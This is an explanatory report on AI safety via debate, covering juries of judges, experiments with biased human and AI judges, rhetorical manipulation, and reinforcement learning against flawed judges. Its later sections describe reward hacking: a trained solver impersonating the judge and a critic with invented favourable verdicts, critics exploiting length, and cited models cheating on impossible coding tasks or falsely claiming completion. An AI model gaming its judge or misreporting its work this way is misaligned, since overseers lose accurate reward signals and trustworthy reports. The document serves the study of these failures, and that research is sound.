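A debater can almost always find a subject that fools a single judge. Eleven jurors with independent blind spots nearly eliminate the problem, though a debater with 1,000 subjects to choose from would still find one that fools the jury 26% of the time. If the jurors share some blind spots, adding more jurors soon stops helping. On a shared blind spot, a large jury does worse than a single judge, as with any majority vote.

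Juries could make Irving's protocol more useful. If each juror is blind on 10% of subjects, independently of the others, a majority of eleven jurors is blind on only about 0.03%. Developers could then choose a much smaller ε, which would leave Bob fewer answers to overwrite and let Alice win with more of her true claims. But if all jurors are blind on the same 1% of subjects, ε can't safely go below about 1%, no matter how many jurors there are.

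AI jurors would be cheaper than people, but their errors tend to be much more alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 on one benchmark for juries made up of the same Qwen3 model, so a jury of any size is equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent votes. Juries of MiniMax models had correlations of 0.664 to 0.706, equivalent to at most about 1.5 votes. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the jurors received the same prompt.

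Human jurors can differ more, but the developers have to choose people whose differences matter for the question. Eleven transport officials from different cities might all forget the evicted tenants. Replacing one official with a tenant does little if the jurors vote without talking, since the officials still have ten of the eleven votes. If the jurors deliberate first, the tenant can remind the officials who forgot, but may not persuade those who don't care. A confident majority could also talk the tenant out of the right answer.

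## Experiments on biased judges

Theory can show how accurate a judge has to be for honest debaters to win, but finding out how accurate people are takes experiments. Four recent studies tested judges who held a mistaken belief, who had already seen an AI system's answer, or who faced a debater using rhetorical tricks. All four used questions with known answers, so their results don't cover errors in values.

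In most earlier experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The first, in 2022, found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about the text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success, and in the second study non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges and found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues review this history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and add their own experiments with 507 people.

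### Debate against a mistaken belief

Carro and colleagues asked each participant about one of ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements. For supersonic flight, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the United States funded research into such flights and gave up when they proved unviable. People's general and specific answers matched about two thirds of the time.

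Next, 92 participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people instead questioned a single AI adviser, a set-up known as consultancy. The researchers told the adviser which statement to defend, and it defended the true and false statements equally often. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

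*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people with stronger opinions. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. The AI debaters and advisers (all GPT-4o) could cite reference documents, and participants could question them over three rounds. Each procedure had 448 sessions.

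This is the share of correct answers in both studies, before and after:

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues: false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

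The second row is the best evidence that debate can correct a systematic error. These 45 people held a false belief that led most of them to the wrong answer, and the debate raised the number who were right from 9 to 20. But the other 25 were still wrong, and the gain is not statistically significant for this group alone.

The overall gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. The debate group started ten points below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differed by only 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points at that stage, but neither rise was significant.

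Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same development. The participants were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the debated question. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is also compatible with guessing.

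The COVID-19 study has more sessions but provides less evidence about correcting a bias, because the sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else (62.0% against 64.2%). Their general views apparently caused few extra mistakes on these claims, so the debate had little bias to correct. Both groups' accuracy rose by about seven percentage points.

How confident judges were in a wrong answer seems to have mattered more. In debates, they corrected 61.5% of their low-confidence wrong answers but only 33.3% of their high-confidence ones. A blind spot is more likely to resemble a high-confidence error.

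### How much a single adviser can do

Rahman and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after talking to an adviser, so they don't measure improvement over what judges believed beforehand. Mainstream judges appear to benefit more because the adviser did them more harm. When it argued for a false answer, about 60% of mainstream judges who had started out right gave up the correct answer, compared with 39% of sceptics. The sceptics' 4.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

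An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline for debate. Across both groups, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the truth and about 37% when it defended a falsehood. If judges trusted a better adviser just as much, they would reach 70% accuracy with one that was right 70% of the time, the same as with debate, and 79% with one that was right 90% of the time.

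Such an adviser would look excellent on average, yet people would still accept most of its false answers. A developer who wants to use the judge's approval as a training signal most needs the judge to be right about those answers, because approving them would reward mistakes.

### Judges who know the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues used this more realistic kind of adviser in their experiments. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that its first answer was right on exactly three out of four.

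In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then talked to an older OpenAI model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but always accepting the model's first answer would have given 75%.

Half of the participants also read an argument for each of the two possible answers before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant in the planned test. They were also less inclined to follow the model. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up giving the model's answer an 74% chance of being right after reading both arguments, and 83% without them. When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison,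 so the result needs replicating.

Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read these 72 conversations to find out how. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together the answer from its responses. That method depends on the model being inconsistent, and a model that was confidently mistaken or deceptive might give the same answer however people asked.

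In the second study, the researchers gave people better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 suggested they could research to check its answer. The list didn't help. People who received it got 73% of the study questions right, and people without it got 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

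After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of a second wave of participants, who received $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and believe whatever supports an existing view. Someone who already expects the answer to be right may find one true detail in it and take that as proof of the rest.

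The experiment can't fully rule out another explanation. Some questions may themselves be misleading, so that a layperson who researches them honestly finds more support for the wrong answer. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to compare people who knew GPT-4's answer with a large group who did the same research without knowing it.

Ten people researched the questions without any help from an AI. They scored 73% on average, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 among those who had seen GPT-4's answers without the list. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. The smaller spread among people who had seen the answers is what one would expect if most of them adopted those answers, including the mistakes.

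This can happen even when judges don't see the AI's answer. Staff at an AI company who are asked to decide whether a new model is trustworthy can guess what the model will claim, and they may have good reasons to expect it to be competent. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. Hiding which side of a debate the model favours would help when the judge can't guess it, but the city official can probably guess that an AI hired by the tram's promoter favours the tram.

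### A second look at an earlier success

A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that people can supervise a stronger model simply by talking to it. People who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a pattern that doesn't fit that explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange, in both the original data and a replication. Part of the success could come from a simpler strategy, in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model tells them.

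Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the others, they score 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%. They beat the model without finding a flaw in any of its arguments. This advantage disappears if the model improves until it correctly answers every question the person can.

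The reanalysis is suggestive but not decisive. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, which would also make long conversations look unsuccessful. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy does not explain why the person and model together did well on reading-comprehension questions in the same study. Still, the reanalysis gives a reason to doubt that the original result would hold for models that know more than their judges about everything.

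### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In the experiments so far, the researchers told the AI systems to be persuasive but did not have them target a particular weakness. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University did so in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about four detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story, and the judges learned about it only from the debate. For each story there was one plain version, and there were 16 versions in which one debater used a rhetorical manipulation:

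- anchoring, which presents information early so that it colours whatever follows
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon, which makes an argument sound more expert without adding to it
- verbosity, which makes the argument longer

Each of 369 participants judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. The researchers applied each manipulation to the true side in half of the manipulated versions and to the false side in the other half. This allowed them to measure how far it moved the verdict regardless of who was right:

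shift = ½ × (share choosing side A when A manipulates − share choosing side A when B manipulates).

The shift was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the one that used a manipulation would win about 58.6% of the time.

The estimates for the single manipulations were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. At most about 80 people saw each manipulation, so none of the estimates was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The verbosity estimate may also include an effect of content, because the longer version contained an extra supporting reason.

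Two features of the design probably made the manipulations look more powerful than they would be in a live debate. Gefei Liu and colleagues first tested the manipulated debates on six AI models. They kept only those that moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none away, and rewrote the rest. They also left the other side's turns unchanged from the plain version, so the opponent could not object to the fallacy or explain the jargon.

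Such an objection might have helped. After giving their verdicts, 30% of the participants who had judged a manipulated debate correctly identified which side had used a manipulation. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. They may have resisted the manipulation because they noticed it, or they may have found fault with that side only because they had already decided against it.

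The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, with the truthful side going first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could arise just because the stories where it went first were easier. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on something else, such as motive. Pointing judges towards physical evidence may be worth trying, but this result is also hard to interpret, because such evidence may have been more conclusive in some stories than in others.

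### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several human judges do better than one. They used answers they had already collected to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. They then calculated what each group would have decided by majority vote, and with votes weighted by each person's stated confidence.

The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the unweighted vote in 45, which is too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

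The majority vote helped only once the debates had raised the average judge's accuracy above 50%, as the arithmetic of voting predicts. But in groups where most people started with the false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 19.4% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it.

Weighting by confidence can work only if confident people are more often right. Confident judges were more accurate in these debates. Those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the sample. But the single adviser raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Discussing a debate in small groups raised confidence from 66 to 71, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A developer who wants to weight votes by confidence should therefore record each judge's confidence before the discussion.

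The discussions lasted three to ten minutes, and the researchers did not choose group members for having different views. A longer discussion that included someone with relevant experience might do more. In another experiment, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models, one defending each side. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

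### AI models as judges

The same debates had very different effects on AI judges' accuracy. When Carro and colleagues simply asked models for their verdicts, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models could probably have answered many of the questions correctly without a debate, so the debates had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it.

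The researchers gave the judge models a true or a false general belief in their instructions. With debate, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, although neither change was significant by itself. With a false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, so debate doesn't make every model stick to its belief.

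The same pattern was clearer in panels of several AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the debate raised the accuracy of judges with a true belief from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered that of judges with a false belief from 10.9% to 3.9%. This happened in every type of panel tested, including those that mixed models from different companies. After reading both sides, the AI judges held more firmly to the side they had started on, whereas people with a false belief had moved towards the truth.

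This may not be a bias in the ordinary sense. The models were told to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following its instructions correctly.

When the judges then discussed their answers, they tended to join the majority. In the panels of three copies, 25.1% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the researchers required the panels to agree, 53.8% of the minority gave in, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Lone dissenters who were right gave in somewhat more often than those who were wrong, even though the ones who were right had been more confident.

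The researchers gave the majority a false belief in half of the panels and a true one in the other half. Most panels reached the answer their majority had started with, so accuracy near 50% doesn't mean that they were guessing. After the debate, a vote among three copies was right 53.8% of the time, and seven copies did not do significantly better.

Discussion helped mixed panels of seven judges, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of the same model. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority changed their answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The researchers had also given the mixed judges different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may come from the backgrounds, the different models or both.

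Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges. They gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants' demographic details and views on COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The debates drew on reference documents that may have been new to the judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and least when it has to change a belief, which would explain much of the difference between the two studies. If so, a panel of AI judges is better at correcting errors caused by ignorance than errors caused by firmly held beliefs.

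### Average accuracy and a determined opponent

A judge can learn from a debate and still be swayed by how an argument is presented. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, two equally capable debaters argued under the same rules, and the debater on the true side had useful information for people who were mistaken. Gefei Liu and colleagues changed the presentation on only one side, and the verdict moved towards that side whether it was right or wrong.

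After reading a debate, people in the first study chose the true answer 57.6% of the time. If manipulation by the false side reduced this rate by 8.6 points, the average reduction in the detective stories, they would choose the true answer 49.0% of the time. The exact figure means little because the stories and the scientific questions are very different, but the benefit of debate over guessing is small enough that a moderate amount of rhetoric could cancel it.

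Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average performance, since their debaters had to defend fixed statements and couldn't choose claims on which people are easy to fool. The debaters also didn't know what the judges believed, so their arguments weren't tailored to them.

A debater who can try out several arguments has an advantage that such averages don't capture. Suppose a debater writes ten versions of a false argument, with win rates that average 40% and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the ten would win about 55% of the time. The debater doesn't know which one that is, but can test them on AI models standing in for people, much as Gefei Liu and colleagues did. If the models' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with people's, the top-rated version would win about 48% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, it would win more than half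 the time, at about 52%.

The honest debater can do the same, but none of the four studies tested what happens when both do. If both sides present their arguments equally well, the effects may cancel and leave the judge to decide on the evidence. But some errors favour one answer regardless of who argues for it, such as the official's belief that tram passengers used to drive. The debater arguing for the false answer then needs less rhetorical skill to win, because the honest debater has to overcome the belief as well as the opponent.

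High average accuracy is therefore useful to a developer mainly when the debaters aren't looking for the judge's mistakes. To learn how accurate the judge is when debaters do look for them, the developer has to let debaters see past verdicts and adjust their arguments, then measure accuracy again on new questions. The manipulations in the detective stories came from instructions the researchers wrote, and no debater in that study had learned from experience which ones worked.

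## What training against a flawed judge does to its errors

Unlike the scripted debaters in the detective stories, a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from experience. It tries many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A student that imitates a judge's labels encounters the judge's errors about as often as the judge makes them, but a model rewarded for the judge's approval learns to produce the answers that the judge overrates.

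### Picking the judge's favourite

Suppose an AI system proposes answers to the city official's questions. Of its proposals, 60% are right, 38% are wrong in ways the official notices, and 2% are wrong but please the official more than any right answer. On a random sample, the official would misjudge only 2% of proposals. But if the developer generates n proposals for each question and keeps the official's favourite, the chance that it is a pleasing error is 1 − 0.98^n.

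| Proposals per question | Favourite is right | Wrong, and the official notices | Pleasing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | under 0.1% | 18% |
| 35 | 49% | under 0.1% | 51% |
| 100 | 13% | under 0.1% | 87% |

Selection helps at first because it removes errors the official can see. Accuracy peaks at four proposals, then falls as a wider search finds more errors that please the official. The official's scores keep rising throughout, so they don't show where accuracy peaked. Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually. If each training step raises the odds of an error that pleases the official by 10%, such errors grow from 2% of answers to half in 41 steps.

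Having the official score every proposal several times and averaging the scores doesn't correct the preference for pleasing errors. Suppose the official's scores average 7 points for a right answer and 8 for a pleasing error, and single scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the official scores each answer once, the right one wins 36% of the time, by luck. With the average of eight scores it wins 16% of the time, and with a hundred almost never. Averaging reduces the random variation but leaves the one-point preference unchanged, so the pleasing error wins more often. Averaging does reduce a different error. The top single score among a hundred equally good answers is about 5 points too high, and averaging eight scores per answer reduces this to 1.8.

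The table assumes that every question has pleasing errors. Suppose instead that only questions about trams have them, that these are a tenth of all questions, and that 20% of the proposals for them are pleasing errors. A single proposal is still a pleasing error 2% of the time. With ten proposals the figure rises to 9%, and it can never exceed 10%. A blind spot therefore does limited damage if the system can't choose its subject and the trick that works on trams doesn't work on other subjects.

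Selection can also increase the harm from an error in values. Suppose the official compares tram routes whose yearly benefits to other people average 100 million euros, with a standard deviation of 20 million. The evicted tenants' losses average 30 million, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Busy streets have more passengers and more tenants, so benefits and losses have a correlation of 0.5. The official ignores the tenants and picks the best of a hundred routes. On average, the chosen route brings other people 150 million and costs the tenants 43 million. The official therefore overestimates its net benefit by 43 million, compared with 30 million for an average route, although the weight given to the tenants is zero in both cases. In this example, the chosen route is still better than an average one when the tenants' losses are counted, but it wouldn't be if those losses rose faster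 than the benefits.

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment measured this kind of selection in 2026 on 28 programming, puzzle and proof problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored them as the judge. On ten programming problems, picking the top-scoring solution from larger sets raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct programs. On visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When the judge also read a critique of each solution, the harm on the programming problems disappeared. The sample was small, and the researchers chose problems that Sonnet often got wrong.

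### Training against people and against models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgments. The researchers hired evaluators from universities and the freelance site Upwork to check a model's answers, from before and after training, to questions about long texts and programming that had known answers. For a fair comparison, they measured how often people accepted a wrong answer using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They concluded that training had made the model more convincing without making it correspondingly more correct.

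Early attempts to train models through debate had mixed results, and one in 2023 failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. But its debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of which were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model that chooses its own answers more accurate.

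Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge. In the baseline, a solver writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic writes a short critique before the judge votes, and its reward is the share of votes against the solver. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both solver and critic and learns from both roles.

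The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, as a new AI model might overtake the model that supervises it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy and to train one other model for comparison.

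In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. With a critic, that correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

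The two-point gap between the peaks matters less than what happened afterwards, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run and could easily train past its peak. The gap is also less certain than the reported 99.9% probability that debate was better suggests. That probability was calculated as if several attempts at the same problem were independent, and it comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs.

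### What the solver learned to do

By the time the baseline run was 30% complete, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, and the share later approached 100%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem is to count the orders in which a secretary could type the letters that remain after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 has already been typed. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. The solver included invented favourable verdicts from the critic and the judge alongside its shortcut, and called the case an easy win. The real judge repeated the same steps and accepted the answer.

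Taking eight votes per solution didn't prevent this, as the arithmetic of selection predicts when all eight come from the same model. Two other remedies made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, the solver learned to exploit it faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time, accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and fell faster, perhaps because the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. This is some evidence against the idea that small steps expose errors by themselves, although the solver chose the steps and the judge still saw all of them at once.

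The researchers also trained models on a fifth of the data, and found that learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, an error that pleases the judge won't stay confined to a tenth of the questions the way it did in the tram example, because errors such as invented praise work on any subject.

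### Critics who exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. According to a blog post by the team, the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, so the exact limit doesn't seem to matter much. But a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

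Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and quibbled over the wording of problems. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, since it earned reward only when the solver lost. The team accepts some of this behavior because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training, so a dishonest critique does harm only if it distorts the solver's reward.

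Honest critiques may not be enough either. The researchers trained a separate critic on correct answers and rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Either the judge rarely changed its vote or its votes were too noisy for the critic to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the exploitation of the judge got worse over time.

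The solver can still improve under a flawed judge as long as right solutions win more often than wrong ones.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's verdicts correct | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 78% | 40 points |
| Critic exploits the judge | 30% | 10% | 36% | 20 points |
| Solver exploits the judge | 95% | 95% | 86% | none |

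The judge's accuracy is a poor measure of whether training is going well. A bluffing critic makes the judge wrong most of the time, yet the solver still does better by being right. When the solver fools the judge, the verdicts still look respectable, but the solver is no longer rewarded for telling the truth. A bluffing critic becomes dangerous when its bluffs work better against some true answers than against the false alternatives. If the critic can easily talk the official out of believing that tram passengers used to take the bus, the solver will learn to leave that fact out.

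### A judge who follows the critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports experiments without any training. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model propose a solution and the same model, acting as a critic, agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then classified the solution as right or wrong. They compared this with letting the proposer argue for its solution unopposed. They scored the judge's classifications using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

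Debate raised the score for three of the five pairs of models. A Qwen pair gained 14.0 points on programming (7.3 with a simpler prompt). On visual puzzles, a Gemini pair gained 14.0 points and a Claude pair gained 15.7. In all three cases the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the solver to repeat it.

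The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better at classifying solutions than the judge was alone, and their judges did less checking of their own when they had a critic. In sampled correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it summarised the objection instead of testing it.

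In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and found that even successful judges rely heavily on the critic. The judge in the stronger Qwen pair had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool a critic are probably harder for the judge too, which explains some of the drop. The researchers still suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge accepting the critic's verdict without checking it.

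The apparent benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss pair seemed to gain from debate, scoring 0.746 with it and 0.682 when the proposer argued unopposed. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution with no arguments. For that pair, debate only undid the harm the proposer's advocacy had caused.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies rewarded their critics for different things and put them under different amounts of pressure.

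| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training | Solver and critic | Solver and critic | None |
| Critic's task | Defeat the solution | Defeat the solution | Agree or disagree with it |
| Solver at the start | Room to improve | Near the ceiling until the researchers restricted its reasoning | Room to improve |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed informative | Critic exploited them | Better in three of five pairs |

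Elasky and colleagues measured whether a critic helps before it has learned what misleads the judge. At that stage, a judge who trusts an accurate critic does well. After training, the same trust is a weakness because the critic's reward depends on the judge's verdict and no longer on accuracy. That would explain why Wells and colleagues saw more exploitation, as did Kenton and colleagues until they limited the critic's words.

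The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak, so a critic could often win by finding a real mistake. Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of their easier problems. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which made room for improvement but may also have left the critic too little space to locate real errors. The two experiments also used different judges and models, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributed.

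Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from selecting the critic's strongest critiques, while Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. These findings can both be true, because the solver in the Arcadia experiment could only choose among 50 solutions written in advance, none of them adapted to the critic. Over a long training run, a solver can discover what a fixed critic overlooks and exploit it, just as it can with a fixed judge.

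### When AI systems do the safety research

Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI apply the idea of selection pressure to alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), they consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish whether the next one is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Their argument doesn't require the agents to sabotage anything:

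1. A safety assessment depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how well a test of honesty predicts a model's behaviour after release.
2. Agents that learn from those judgments will produce research with systematic errors that reviewers don't notice.
3. Such errors will be harder to find than the errors in human research.
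4. Later research can't be relied on to correct them in time, because developers may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

They give several reasons for the third step. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Some arguments may be beyond human understanding, and reviewers with a large volume of papers to read are under pressure to hurry.

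Agents could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more harm if more of their mistakes are subtle. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones. Among 1,000 papers by people, 90 have an obvious flaw and 10 have a subtle one, so 12 or 13 flawed papers pass. Among 1,000 papers by agents, 10 have an obvious flaw and 40 have a subtle one. The agents make half as many mistakes, but 32 or 33 of their flawed papers pass.

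This argument is weakest when applied to present systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily. The prediction is about harder tasks, where nobody has a good way to count the errors that reviewers miss.

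### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is sound. Suppose the chance that a new model is scheming is 20% before any research, and ten papers each report that the model passed a different test. An honest model passes each test with probability 0.9 and a scheming one with probability 0.45. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%.

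Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how such models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming model passes as easily as an honest one. The chance of scheming is then 2.5%, about a hundred times higher. Another hundred papers that rely on the theory would lower that chance only to 2.4%. More evidence of the same kind soon stops helping, just as more votes from copies of one judge do.

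Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such correlations: agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Some correlations are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others exist only across a group of papers, with no two of them correlated, so comparing papers in pairs would miss them.

One option is to base the assessment on a few key papers, but then the result depends entirely on the agent that picks them. Another, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest, is to have an agent condense a body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but this wouldn't expose a false theory that runs through all the original papers, since the separate agent could still predict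 their conclusions well.

### How the argument fares against the debate experiments

The baseline run by Kenton and colleagues supports the claim about selection pressure. The judge stayed the same throughout, but its verdicts became less informative as the solver learned which wrong answers it would accept.

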